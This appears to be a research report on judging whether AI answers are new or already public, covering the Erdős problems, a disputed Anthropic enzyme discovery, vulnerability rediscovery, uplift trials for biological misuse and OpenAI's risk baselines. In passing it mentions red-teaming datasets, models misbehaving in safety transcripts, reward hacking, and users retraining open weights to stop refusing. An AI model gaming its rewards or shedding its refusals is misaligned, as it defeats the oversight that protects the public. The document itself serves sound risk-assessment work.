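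Feng and colleagues think even the four remaining results may not be new, because people may have found them years ago and not thought them worth publishing. In their experience, mathematicians rarely duplicate published work in this way. They suggest that AI solutions to Erdős problems do so often because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. According to a count cited by Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved since October 2025, mostly by finding existing literature.

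A result is more likely to be new if many experts have tried and failed to get it, because they would probably have come across a published solution. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a later case in which GPT-5.4 Pro needed only a single prompt to solve a problem that leading mathematicians had failed to solve. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test published by the research group Epoch AI, relies on similar reasoning. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) used 68 problems that Bloom had picked for their interest and difficulty from 652 still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, solved 3% of them. The test checks solutions with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but Lean cannot check whether anyone has proved the same thing before.

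### Borrowed ideas in new words

Mathematicians can at least agree on what counts as the same result, but a research idea may be an old method described in new terms. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for precedents for 50 AI-written research documents about language models and related subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them for the study, and the other 14 were examples that earlier researchers had published to show what AI could do.

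The experts scored each document from 1 (original) to 5 (every part of the method matches one or two earlier papers). A score of 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi checked every 4 and 5 by emailing the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of the 50 cases, or 24%. The share was 36% when cases whose authors could not be reached were included. One document's "resonance graph" was a weighted adjacency matrix, a standard way of recording how strongly items are connected, and the document used it just as an earlier paper had.

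That document came from a study in which experts had rated AI-written proposals as more novel, on average, than human ones. Those experts judged whether the ideas seemed new and were not asked to look for a source. Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume that one existed. This probably helped them find precedents, but it also encouraged them to see copying where there was none. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by at least two points. Gupta and Pruthi's study also had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it does not show that models borrow more than researchers do.

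The model may have borrowed from papers that the program gave it rather than from its training data, because the program that produced the 36 new proposals first searched a database for related papers and passed them to the model. The experts considered only papers available by April 2024, the model's training cut-off, so they may have missed later papers that the search supplied.

Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic checkers on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had deliberately copied from published papers and reworded. The checkers recognised about 89% of the copies when they were given the source paper, but when they had to find it in a database, they caught 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 it was given. The test included no original proposals, so it didn't measure how often the checkers wrongly flag original work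 as copied. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-5's success with the Erdős literature suggests that newer models search much better.

### An enzyme that others had been studying

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. The company had given AI agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to search large DNA databases for similar genes. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that about 950 agents worked for 21 hours and collected more than 200,000 possible enzymes. One agent noticed a sequence repeating at regular intervals in the DNA beside one enzyme's gene. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

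Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for years and had told Claude about it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished paper with Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, and that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts or given its biologists access to them.

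The announcement contained several claims, and they are not equally new:

- **The enzyme:** This was already known. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that Anthropic itself acknowledged this. Mestre is also a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes he had found. Patent offices usually publish applications after 18 months.
- **The repeats and a protein found with them:** Anthropic called this Claude's key contribution. Mestre says his group found them more than a year earlier but had not published.
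- **The RNA made from the repeats:** Anthropic's agents found it in data from a 2022 experiment. Mestre says his group had analysed the same data and shared the result with Claude. Anthropic also did its own laboratory test in bacteria.
- **What the system does:** Anthropic has not established this. It compared the system's structure to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes, and Mestre says that the two are not alike at all.

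Anthropic's statement and Mestre's can therefore both be true. Someone searching the literature might have found no description of the repeats, but would have found people who knew about them after a few phone calls. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes in San Francisco, told the newspaper that Mestre had been discussing the systems with him for years and that many people in the field knew of them. If the discovery had been dangerous, saying that it was already public would have been a poor defence, because knowledge that circulates among specialists is not available to everyone else.

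It is much less clear how Claude reached its result. The agents could have noticed the pattern in the databases they were searching, which contained the relevant DNA, although elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* asserts that the model could have had the information only from Mestre's private material. Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he could not show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more plausible that the company's scientists had known more, and guided the search more closely, than the announcement implied.

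Anthropic could test some of these explanations. The exact prompts, which it has not published, and the agents' logs would show how much direction its scientists gave. It could also repeat the search with a model that finished training before Mestre shared his findings. If that model also found the repeats, his material was not necessary for the discovery, but if it failed, it might only be because an older model is less capable. Outsiders cannot run either check, and membership tests, which work poorly on published text, would be no better at detecting one unpublished draft.

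### Flaws in software

Software flaws are easier to check because security researchers keep public registers of them. The best known, the CVE list, has numbered each reported flaw since 1999. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. After someone discloses the flaw, it becomes a known vulnerability, sometimes called a one-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not installed the fix. If a model reports a flaw, an investigator can test it on the software, look for it in the register and check whether a later version removes it.

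Someone may already have known about a flaw that isn't in the register. Developers sometimes fix flaws without announcing them, and criminals and intelligence agencies keep some flaws secret so they can use them. A flaw can therefore be new to the public record even if attackers already know about it.

An investigator can check that a software flaw became public after a model's training cut-off and still miss a source the model could have copied, as a dispute in 2024 showed. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known vulnerabilities. They reported that it could exploit 87% of them when given the public description and 7% without it. Most of the flaws had become public after the model's training cut-off, and the agent did almost as well on those. The researchers took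 this as a sign of an emerging ability to attack software. Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, pointed out that the agent could search the web, where working attacks on many of the flaws were easy to find. It could therefore have copied attacks that were not in its training data. Fang and colleagues had not released their prompts, so outsiders could not check. Running the agent again without web search would have largely settled the question for GPT-4, which is now mainly of historical interest because models have since found many undisclosed flaws.

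Two people can also find the same flaw without copying each other. In 2017, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in web browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The same year, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined a private collection of about 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such a collection each year. RAND could count only rediscoveries that became public, and the collection may have held flaws that were harder to find.

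Both estimates predate the use of AI to find flaws. If several groups run the same model on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws, so the rates may now be much higher. This also applies to biology, where groups search the same databases with the same few models. Mestre acknowledged that coincidences happen and that everyone in his field does more or less the same things.

Someone who finds a flaw may want to prove it without telling attackers how it works. They can write a report and run it through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, but nobody can work backwards from the string to the file or, in practice, find a second file that gives the same string. The finder publishes the string now and the report after the developer has fixed the flaw, and anyone can then check that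 the two match. If the report is short, the finder should add random text so that nobody can work out its contents by testing guesses against the string. Anthropic published such hashes in April 2026 for flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found and developers had not yet fixed.

A hash proves that someone had a document by a certain date, but not that they were the first to know or where the idea came from. If Mestre had published a hash of his draft in 2025, he could now prove to anyone, without relying on a newspaper to examine his Slack messages, that he had described the repeats before Anthropic did, but not that Claude had used the draft.

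### Estimating what a search missed

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and then see how many of the next catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, can also estimate how many precedents a search has missed. Suppose two people independently look for precedents for the same large batch of chatbot answers. One finds 30 and the other finds 24, and 18 precedents are on both lists. The first searcher found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If she also found 75% of all the precedents that exist, her 30 imply a total of 40:

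total ≈ (30 × 24) ÷ 18 = 40

Together they found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different precedents, so they probably missed about 4. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. If the overlap were 15 instead of 18, the estimated total would be 48 and the number missed would be 9.

The calculation assumes that a precedent found by one searcher is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. This fails if both use the same search engine and read only English. If there were 20 more precedents in Russian journals that neither can read, their lists and the estimate would stay the same, but they would have missed 24 precedents instead of 4. Some precedents are also easier to find than others, so both searchers find the prominent ones and miss the obscure ones, which again makes the estimate too small. If the searchers divide the literature between them, the overlap shrinks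 and the estimate becomes too large. People who search in different ways, such as a librarian and a specialist who asks colleagues, are a better choice, although both will still tend to find the famous papers.

The formula can't be used when neither searcher finds a precedent, because it would divide zero by zero. But their record on other answers can help estimate the chance that they both missed one. In the example, the first searcher finds 75% of precedents and the second finds 60%, so the chance that both miss a precedent is 25% × 40% = 10%. Suppose they examine 130 answers, of which 90 have precedents, the same proportion as in Feng and colleagues' 13 correct solutions. They would miss the precedents for 9 of the 90 and correctly find none for the other 40. If neither searcher found a precedent for an answer, there would therefore be about an 18% chance (9 in 49) that it had one. The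 chance would be higher if the searchers tended to miss the same precedents.

### When the search spreads the hazard

If a chatbot's answer is dangerous, looking for precedents can spread it. An investigator who types its claims into a search engine or a plagiarism checker gives them to another company, which may store them. Asking a specialist whether an idea is new reveals it to someone who probably understands it better than most people. A public appeal for precedents, which worked well for the Erdős problems, would show everyone what to look for.

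The results of such a check are hazardous too. To check a procedure, an investigator may have to find a source for every step, and the resulting file would collect information that had been scattered across the literature. Publishing the conclusion can also do harm, because readers learn where to find the answer if the investigator names an existing paper, and learn that the chatbot's answer is worth having if she says it is new.

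Some precautions reduce these risks. Investigators can search a copy of the literature on their own computers instead of using an online service. They can ask specialists about a broad topic before revealing the specific claim, or divide the claims among several people so that nobody sees the whole answer. But a person who sees only one step may not recognise a paper that describes the combination, and people who search for different claims do not produce the overlapping lists that capture-recapture requires.

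Cryptography can help with exact comparisons. SecureDNA, a screening service that Kevin Esvelt helped found, checks orders for synthetic DNA against a list of hazardous sequences without revealing the list to the customer or the order to the service. This works because a computer can compare DNA sequences as strings of letters. No similar tool can reliably recognise a dangerous idea expressed in different words.

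A small group of vetted searchers could examine a dangerous answer in private and publish only a verdict on whether the answer is new. They could also publish the results of a trial on harmless answers whose precedents other people already knew, which would show how often the group misses a precedent, at least in the harmless field. Without such a trial, outsiders have to take a verdict of "already public" on trust, as with the biologists who reviewed Esvelt's Gemini chats for Google.

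## Does a model add danger if everything it says is public?

If investigators find a precedent for every claim in a chatbot's dangerous answer, the company can truthfully say that the information was public. To show that the answer was also harmless, it needs a longer argument:

1. The content of the answer is public.
2. Anyone who would misuse it could have found it, put it together and recognised it as correct without the model.
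3. The model saves such a person nothing that matters, such as months of work or a string of failed attempts.
4. Therefore, the model adds no risk.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it depends mostly on the second and third. The first mainly supports the second, since people can't find what nobody has published. In their statements about particular chats, Google and OpenAI gave only the first premise.

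A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out a method for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about open-weight models. Under this method, someone who claims that a model is dangerous should describe the threat, then the risk and defences that exist without the model, before showing what risk the model adds and how hard it would be to defend against. Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against this method and found most of them incomplete.

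### The case for each premise

The first premise is often true. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial in which the company reviewed participants' searches. Step-by-step protocols, even for quite dangerous pandemic agents, were easier to find than the company had expected. This also gives the second premise some support, although everyone in the trial had studied biology at university.

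A blogger called 1a3orn made a stronger case for the second premise in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), which examined the evidence in a policy paper on the dangers of open models. Much of that evidence came from work with no control group. A classroom exercise at MIT the same year shows the problem. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour, and the chatbots named several pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Nobody gave similar students an hour with a search engine and a biology textbook, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. The objection is sound, but the second premise is unproven too, because nobody knows how far the students would have got without the chatbots.

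For the third premise, Aidan Peppin and colleagues argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that information is only one part of what an attack requires. An attacker also has to get materials, do the laboratory work and release the result, so a study of information alone cannot establish the overall risk. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, which sells language models, but anyone can check the argument with numbers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of working out a sound plan, a 10% chance of making the weapon and a 20% chance of using it as intended, the chance of getting through all three stages is 1%. A perfect source of information would raise the first chance to 100% and the overall chance to 2%.

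The model has then added only one percentage point, because the later stages are still hard, but it has also doubled the number of successful attacks. Hard later stages limit the gain in percentage points, but the ratio stays the same unless the model affects those stages too. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work, for example, would also raise the chance of success at the second stage.

### Measuring uplift

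Researchers can test the second and third premises together by measuring uplift, the improvement in people's performance when they have the model. If P is the probability of success on a task, then

uplift = P(with the model and the internet) − P(with the internet alone)

Researchers can estimate both probabilities in a trial by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model. If 30 of 100 people succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points. Many researchers report the ratio instead, which here is 1.5. The ratio can make a small change look large. Going from 1 success in 1,000 attempts to 4 in 1,000 quadruples the chance but adds only 0.3 percentage points.

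Uplift trials measure only part of marginal risk, because they fix the number of people who try. Suppose 200 people a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed, so there are two successful attacks a year. A model that raised the success rate to 1.4% would add 0.8 a year. A model that left the success rate at 1% but encouraged another 100 people to try would add one. A model could also reduce the number of successful attacks, for example if its developer reported suspicious questions to the police. Trials with volunteers can't measure that effect either.

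### The early trials

In January 2024, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND published a trial in which 36 people worked in small teams to plan a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that language models at that time did not increase access to dangerous information.

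OpenAI published its own trial the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 people at student level. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Each person wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Experts marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI acknowledged that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects.

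The biologists seem to have gained more than the students, but they also used a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. RAND's teams used public versions and ran into refusals. Refusals can change the results even when the weights are the same. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra with the same weights but fewer refusals, which OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October. On a set of questions about biological risk, it refused 9.4% and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. A trial with the public version therefore measures what an ordinary user gains, but not what someone could get from the weights by getting around the refusals.

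Both of the 2024 trials are now mainly of historical interest, because their models were much weaker than current ones.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in an actual laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work through tasks that model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a type of virus not known to cause disease. Participants worked alone, with objectives but no protocols, and had to pick out the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could use the internet but not language models. The other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers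 that screen for dangerous requests.

Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. For the language model group to do significantly better statistically, about 13 of its members would have had to finish, a rate more than two and a half times that of the internet-only group.

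The researchers therefore pooled the results of all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% chance of containing the true figure if their statistical assumptions are right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. A figure below 1 would mean the models made people less successful. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The internet group's success rate was 6.6%, so this estimate implies a rate of about 9% with the models, with an interval of 4.5% to 15.5%.

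The benefit was easier to see in the earlier stages of the work. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, people with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days earlier. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session.

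Both sides can use these results. Five novices completed the core tasks with search engines and videos, without AI, which broadly fits the second premise. But the study ended after eight weeks, and an attacker who reached the later steps sooner could keep going.

Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) had run a smaller laboratory trial in which ten novices put a human gene into bacteria. Its result was also inconclusive but slightly favoured the models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, or any laboratory trial with experienced biologists.

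### Novices and experts at a computer

The results look very different when the whole task can be done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts without AI had been scored on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

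The trial is weaker evidence than its interval suggests, even though the interval excludes both no effect and a small one. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 people with science backgrounds did the programming tasks, and most completed only one. Most of the multiple-choice sets required participants to select every correct statement from a list, so someone who guessed would usually score close to zero. Low scores in the comparison group make a large ratio easier to reach. For example, if 5% of the novices' answers had been right without a model, 4.16 times as many would still be only 21%.

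The effect probably looked smaller because, for a long virology task, the researchers gave participants the scientific paper on which the task was based. If a model helps mainly by finding the right source, it could not help much with that task.

Anthropic has tested people who know much more. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned the work for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with a model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. No plan was judged fully workable. Anthropic ran this trial on its own product, and outsiders cannot check the tasks or the marking because both would be hazardous to publish. Still, a company that wanted to argue that models add no risk would have little reason to report such a result.

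### Why written tasks and laboratory work diverge

The trials could both be right despite the gap between 4.16 and 1.4, because the problem sets gave people clear questions, while the laboratory participants had to work out what to ask. A novice whose cells have died may not know whether the cause is the temperature, the liquid or her own technique, and a model can only work with what she tells it. Some of a model's help was also lost at the computer, where Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices presumably ignored some good answers or didn't ask for them.

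Mistakes also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test. One wrong answer on a ten-question test loses a tenth of the marks, but one wrong step in a ten-step procedure can ruin all the work. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time completes all ten about 35% of the time. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the models' answers often included incorrect DNA sequences and materials. People who used the models sent in their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

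Among other things, the novices lacked physical skills, such as keeping samples sterile. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Over the trial, the people with models came to see the models as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

This evidence supports the third premise better in some cases than in others. A model from mid-2025 probably gave novices in a laboratory a modest benefit, while a newer model gave substantial help to experts planning on paper. The experts may be more dangerous than the novices because they already have the manual skill. Some of this evidence will also probably go out of date sooner than the rest. Better models may stop supplying wrong sequences, which would remove one of the novices' main difficulties, but they cannot give a person manual skill.

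### How the baseline changes the result

All of these trials compare a model with a baseline, the tools and information that people are assumed to have without it. The choice can decide the result. Suppose that 35% of novices succeed at some task with a new model, and that its developer treats an uplift of 15 percentage points or more as dangerous. The figures below are invented:

| Baseline | Success without the new model | Uplift | Dangerous? |
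|---|---|---|---|
| Search tools of 2021 | 10% | 25 points | Yes |
| Today's internet with AI features blocked | 12% | 23 points | Yes |
| Today's internet with AI search summaries | 22% | 13 points | No |
| Chatbots already on the market | 32% | 3 points | No |

The model is the same in every row. Someone deciding whether to release it next week might reasonably prefer the last row, since people can already use the other chatbots. But a baseline that is updated as new models come out can hide a large change. If each new model added 4 points to the one before, no release would reach the limit of 15 when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth model would have an uplift of 16 points measured against 2021.

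The third row is also where trials can go wrong by accident. Search engines now often print an AI-written summary above their results, so people in an internet-only group may use a language model without meaning to. Suppose that a trial is meant to measure the second row of the table, where the true uplift is 23 points. If half of the comparison group reads summaries that are as helpful as the new model, that half will succeed 35% of the time, and the group as a whole 23.5% of the time. The measured uplift falls to 11.5 points, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model is below the limit. In general,

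measured uplift = (1 − share of the comparison group with equivalent AI help) × true uplift

Real summaries are usually less helpful than a long conversation with a chatbot, so the error would be smaller, but it would still make the model look safer than it is.

Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by telling the comparison group to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI Overview but still shows web pages written with AI. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' laptops and on the laboratory's network. In an exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI tools, in at most a quarter of sessions, and others may have done so without admitting it. Excluding those four people did not change the conclusions.

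A similar mismatch can affect tests without human participants. According to Infobae, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's score on a biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% in October 2026. The testers had let Astra search the web but had not let the comparison models do so. The correction removed a small advantage that came from the search tool rather than the model.

Blocking the summaries is not always right, though. A trial that blocks them estimates what language models as a whole have added, while one that allows them estimates what a new model would add for someone using the internet today. Both are worth knowing, but a company cannot use the second estimate to show that AI has added little danger.

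### OpenAI's 2021 baseline

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks from its models, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Because the baseline is fixed at 2021, it excludes ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, and everything that followed.

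The threshold concerns known threats, which scientists will often have described in print. Under OpenAI's policy, therefore, a model can add risk even if the information it provides was already public. A novice might have read about a weapon in 2021 without being able to make it, and a model that enabled the novice to make it would reach the threshold even if every sentence it wrote had a published source.

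The framework also uses a "net new" test to decide which kinds of risk OpenAI should track. A risk passes if the outcome could not be brought about without advanced AI, using existing tools and resources such as those available in 2021. This includes outcomes that were not possible "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An attack that only a government laboratory could carry out in 2021 would be net new if AI now let a small group do the same, or made the attack much cheaper. Because the test applies to outcomes, a risk can pass even if the model provides no new information.

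Net newness is one of five criteria that a risk must meet. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that a policy limited in this way covers only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The criteria also exclude most ordinary crime. Help with a conventional bomb would probably not count as severe, because OpenAI sets that threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It might not count as net new either, given how many bomb manuals the Justice Department had counted by 1997. OpenAI says that its other safeguards cover less severe harms, so a model may still have to refuse requests that fall outside the framework.

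A fixed date prevents a developer from excusing each model by pointing to the last one. But researchers can't exactly recreate the conditions of 2021 in a trial. They can block chatbots and hide recent web pages, but they can't find many participants who have learned nothing from AI since then. OpenAI also starts from automated tests, which have no comparison group. It treats a score of 80% on the questions about biological risk as a sign of High capability. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to allow for knowledge the model might be withholding. That score shows how much the model may know, but not how many of the answers a novice could have found with a search engine in 2021. OpenAI's framework allows for deeper studies, including laboratory trials, when the company thinks it needs them.

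The baseline year also varies by danger. For AI systems that speed up AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with its own researchers' work in 2024. Its thresholds for cyberattacks have no baseline year and are based on what the model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help.

The 2021 baseline has outlasted several generations of models. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, repeats it almost word for word in the second of three risk tiers for biological and chemical weapons. It doesn't repeat the five criteria when it describes how the company identifies risks. The first tier, which gives no year, is for models with minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines". The two tiers can therefore conflict. A model might fit the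 first tier because it adds little to a search engine of 2026, which may itself contain a language model, and also fit the second because it adds a great deal to the tools of 2021.

In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of its main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. But Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still relied on the April 2025 version in late October, so the new one had apparently not come out. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, and it placed Astra at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September.

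### When other developers move the baseline

Although OpenAI measures biological capability against 2021, it allows itself a more recent baseline when it decides how strong its safeguards should be. Under a clause headed "Marginal risk", it may adjust them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI sets three conditions:

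- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

There is a good argument for such a clause. If a rival offers the same dangerous help without checks, strict refusals by OpenAI would frustrate vaccine researchers while attackers used the rival's model. The argument is strongest when that model is open-weight, since nobody can withdraw it. The clause also requires OpenAI to show that another system gives people the same capability, not just that the information is in a library.

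But the first condition may be easy to meet once such a rival exists. An attacker who can choose between two equally capable models will pick the one with weaker safeguards, so weakening the other adds little risk by this measure. The third condition then allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards almost to the rival's level. If the rival's safeguards stopped 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could in principle reduce its own to 41%. Other developers with the same clause could follow, each truthfully claiming that it had added almost nothing to the existing danger.

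This would leave the world worse off if the first rival later withdrew its model or improved its safeguards, because attackers would still have all the others. Assessing each developer's marginal risk separately would miss this, since each assessment treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed. Under the clause, OpenAI could lower its safeguards in these circumstances, but there is no set date for reviewing the decision and no requirement to restore the safeguards if the rival's model disappears.

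## When are a model's outputs and capabilities themselves public?

Under OpenAI's clause on marginal risk, a rival's model counts as part of what attackers can already get. Chatbots' answers can also become public. An answer that existed only in a private chat last year may be on a web page today. Someone checking a newer model's answer may then find that page and report that the information was already public.

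### Chats in search results

Most chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a web address for it. xAI also made the addresses of shared conversations with its chatbot Grok available to search engines. Forbes (2025) reported in August that xAI had not warned users about this, and that Google estimated it had indexed more than 370,000 of the conversations. Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* that some of them contained harmful instructions.

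Weeks earlier, people had found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, more than 4,500 by Nolan's account. The users whose chats appeared had ticked a box to make them searchable, although some may not have understood what it did. In MediaPost's *OpenAI Flips Switch After Google Indexes Private Chats In Search*, OpenAI's security chief calls the feature a "short-lived experiment". OpenAI removed the feature and said it was working to get the pages out of search results.

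Removing a page from search results does not delete other copies. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that a researcher found over 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, which keeps copies of old web pages. A blog post by the marketing firm Growtika, *ChatGPT Chats Were Indexed Then Removed From Search but Still Remain Online*, reports over 100,000 publicly accessible chats from ChatGPT alone. These counts measure different things, so they can't be added together or used to rank the companies. Google's figure is also only an estimate.

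Once a search engine has indexed a shared chat, anyone who types in the right words can find it. A chatbot's incorrect recipes become just as public as its correct ones, and readers still have no way to tell them apart.

### How outputs get into later training data

Developers collect much of their training data with crawlers, programs that automatically copy web pages and can copy shared chats too. A company's shared chats all have web addresses that begin the same way, so a developer can check its own corpus for them by searching for that beginning. An outsider is much less likely to detect one chat in a secret corpus.

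Researchers also publish conversations deliberately. In 2024, a group that included researchers at the Allen Institute for AI released WildChat, a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share in return for free access. The institute later used some of these conversations to post-train its OLMo models. Anyone can search that training data and find ChatGPT's responses in it.

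Other datasets come from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic published nearly 39,000 such attempts in 2022, and papers on AI safety often include transcripts of models misbehaving. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a blog post, quotes an Anthropic paper whose researchers saw signs that data from two earlier safety papers had influenced their model's behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 gives a clearer example, reporting that early versions of the model sometimes mentioned a company that researchers had invented for one of those two papers. Anthropic traced this to published transcripts in the training data, which means the invented name had worked as an accidental canary string.

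Web pages written by AI are the hardest to identify, because most carry no label. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025 with more than 800,000 articles by Grok, is an exception, but people can copy its text to other sites without saying where they got it. Dates are often the best evidence, because a page that the Internet Archive copied before ChatGPT came out in late 2022 is very unlikely to be a chatbot's work. If an investigator looking for a precedent finds only newer pages, their authors may have got the information from a model, perhaps even the one she is investigating.

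### Public capabilities

A capability is public when anyone can obtain a system that has it. Publishing a model's answers therefore does not make its ability to answer new questions public. A paid chatbot meets the definition only in part, because its developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up these controls over downloaded copies, and users can train their copies to stop refusing. Large models need expensive computers, but people can rent these computers.

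A developer deciding whether to release weights can therefore compare its model with the open-weight models already available. OpenAI did this in August 2025 before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI examined whether attackers could modify the larger model to reach the company's High threshold for biological, chemical or cyber capability, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

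To find out, OpenAI's researchers made two private versions of the model, one as capable as possible in biology and the other in cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the biology version with three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It also compares both versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High.

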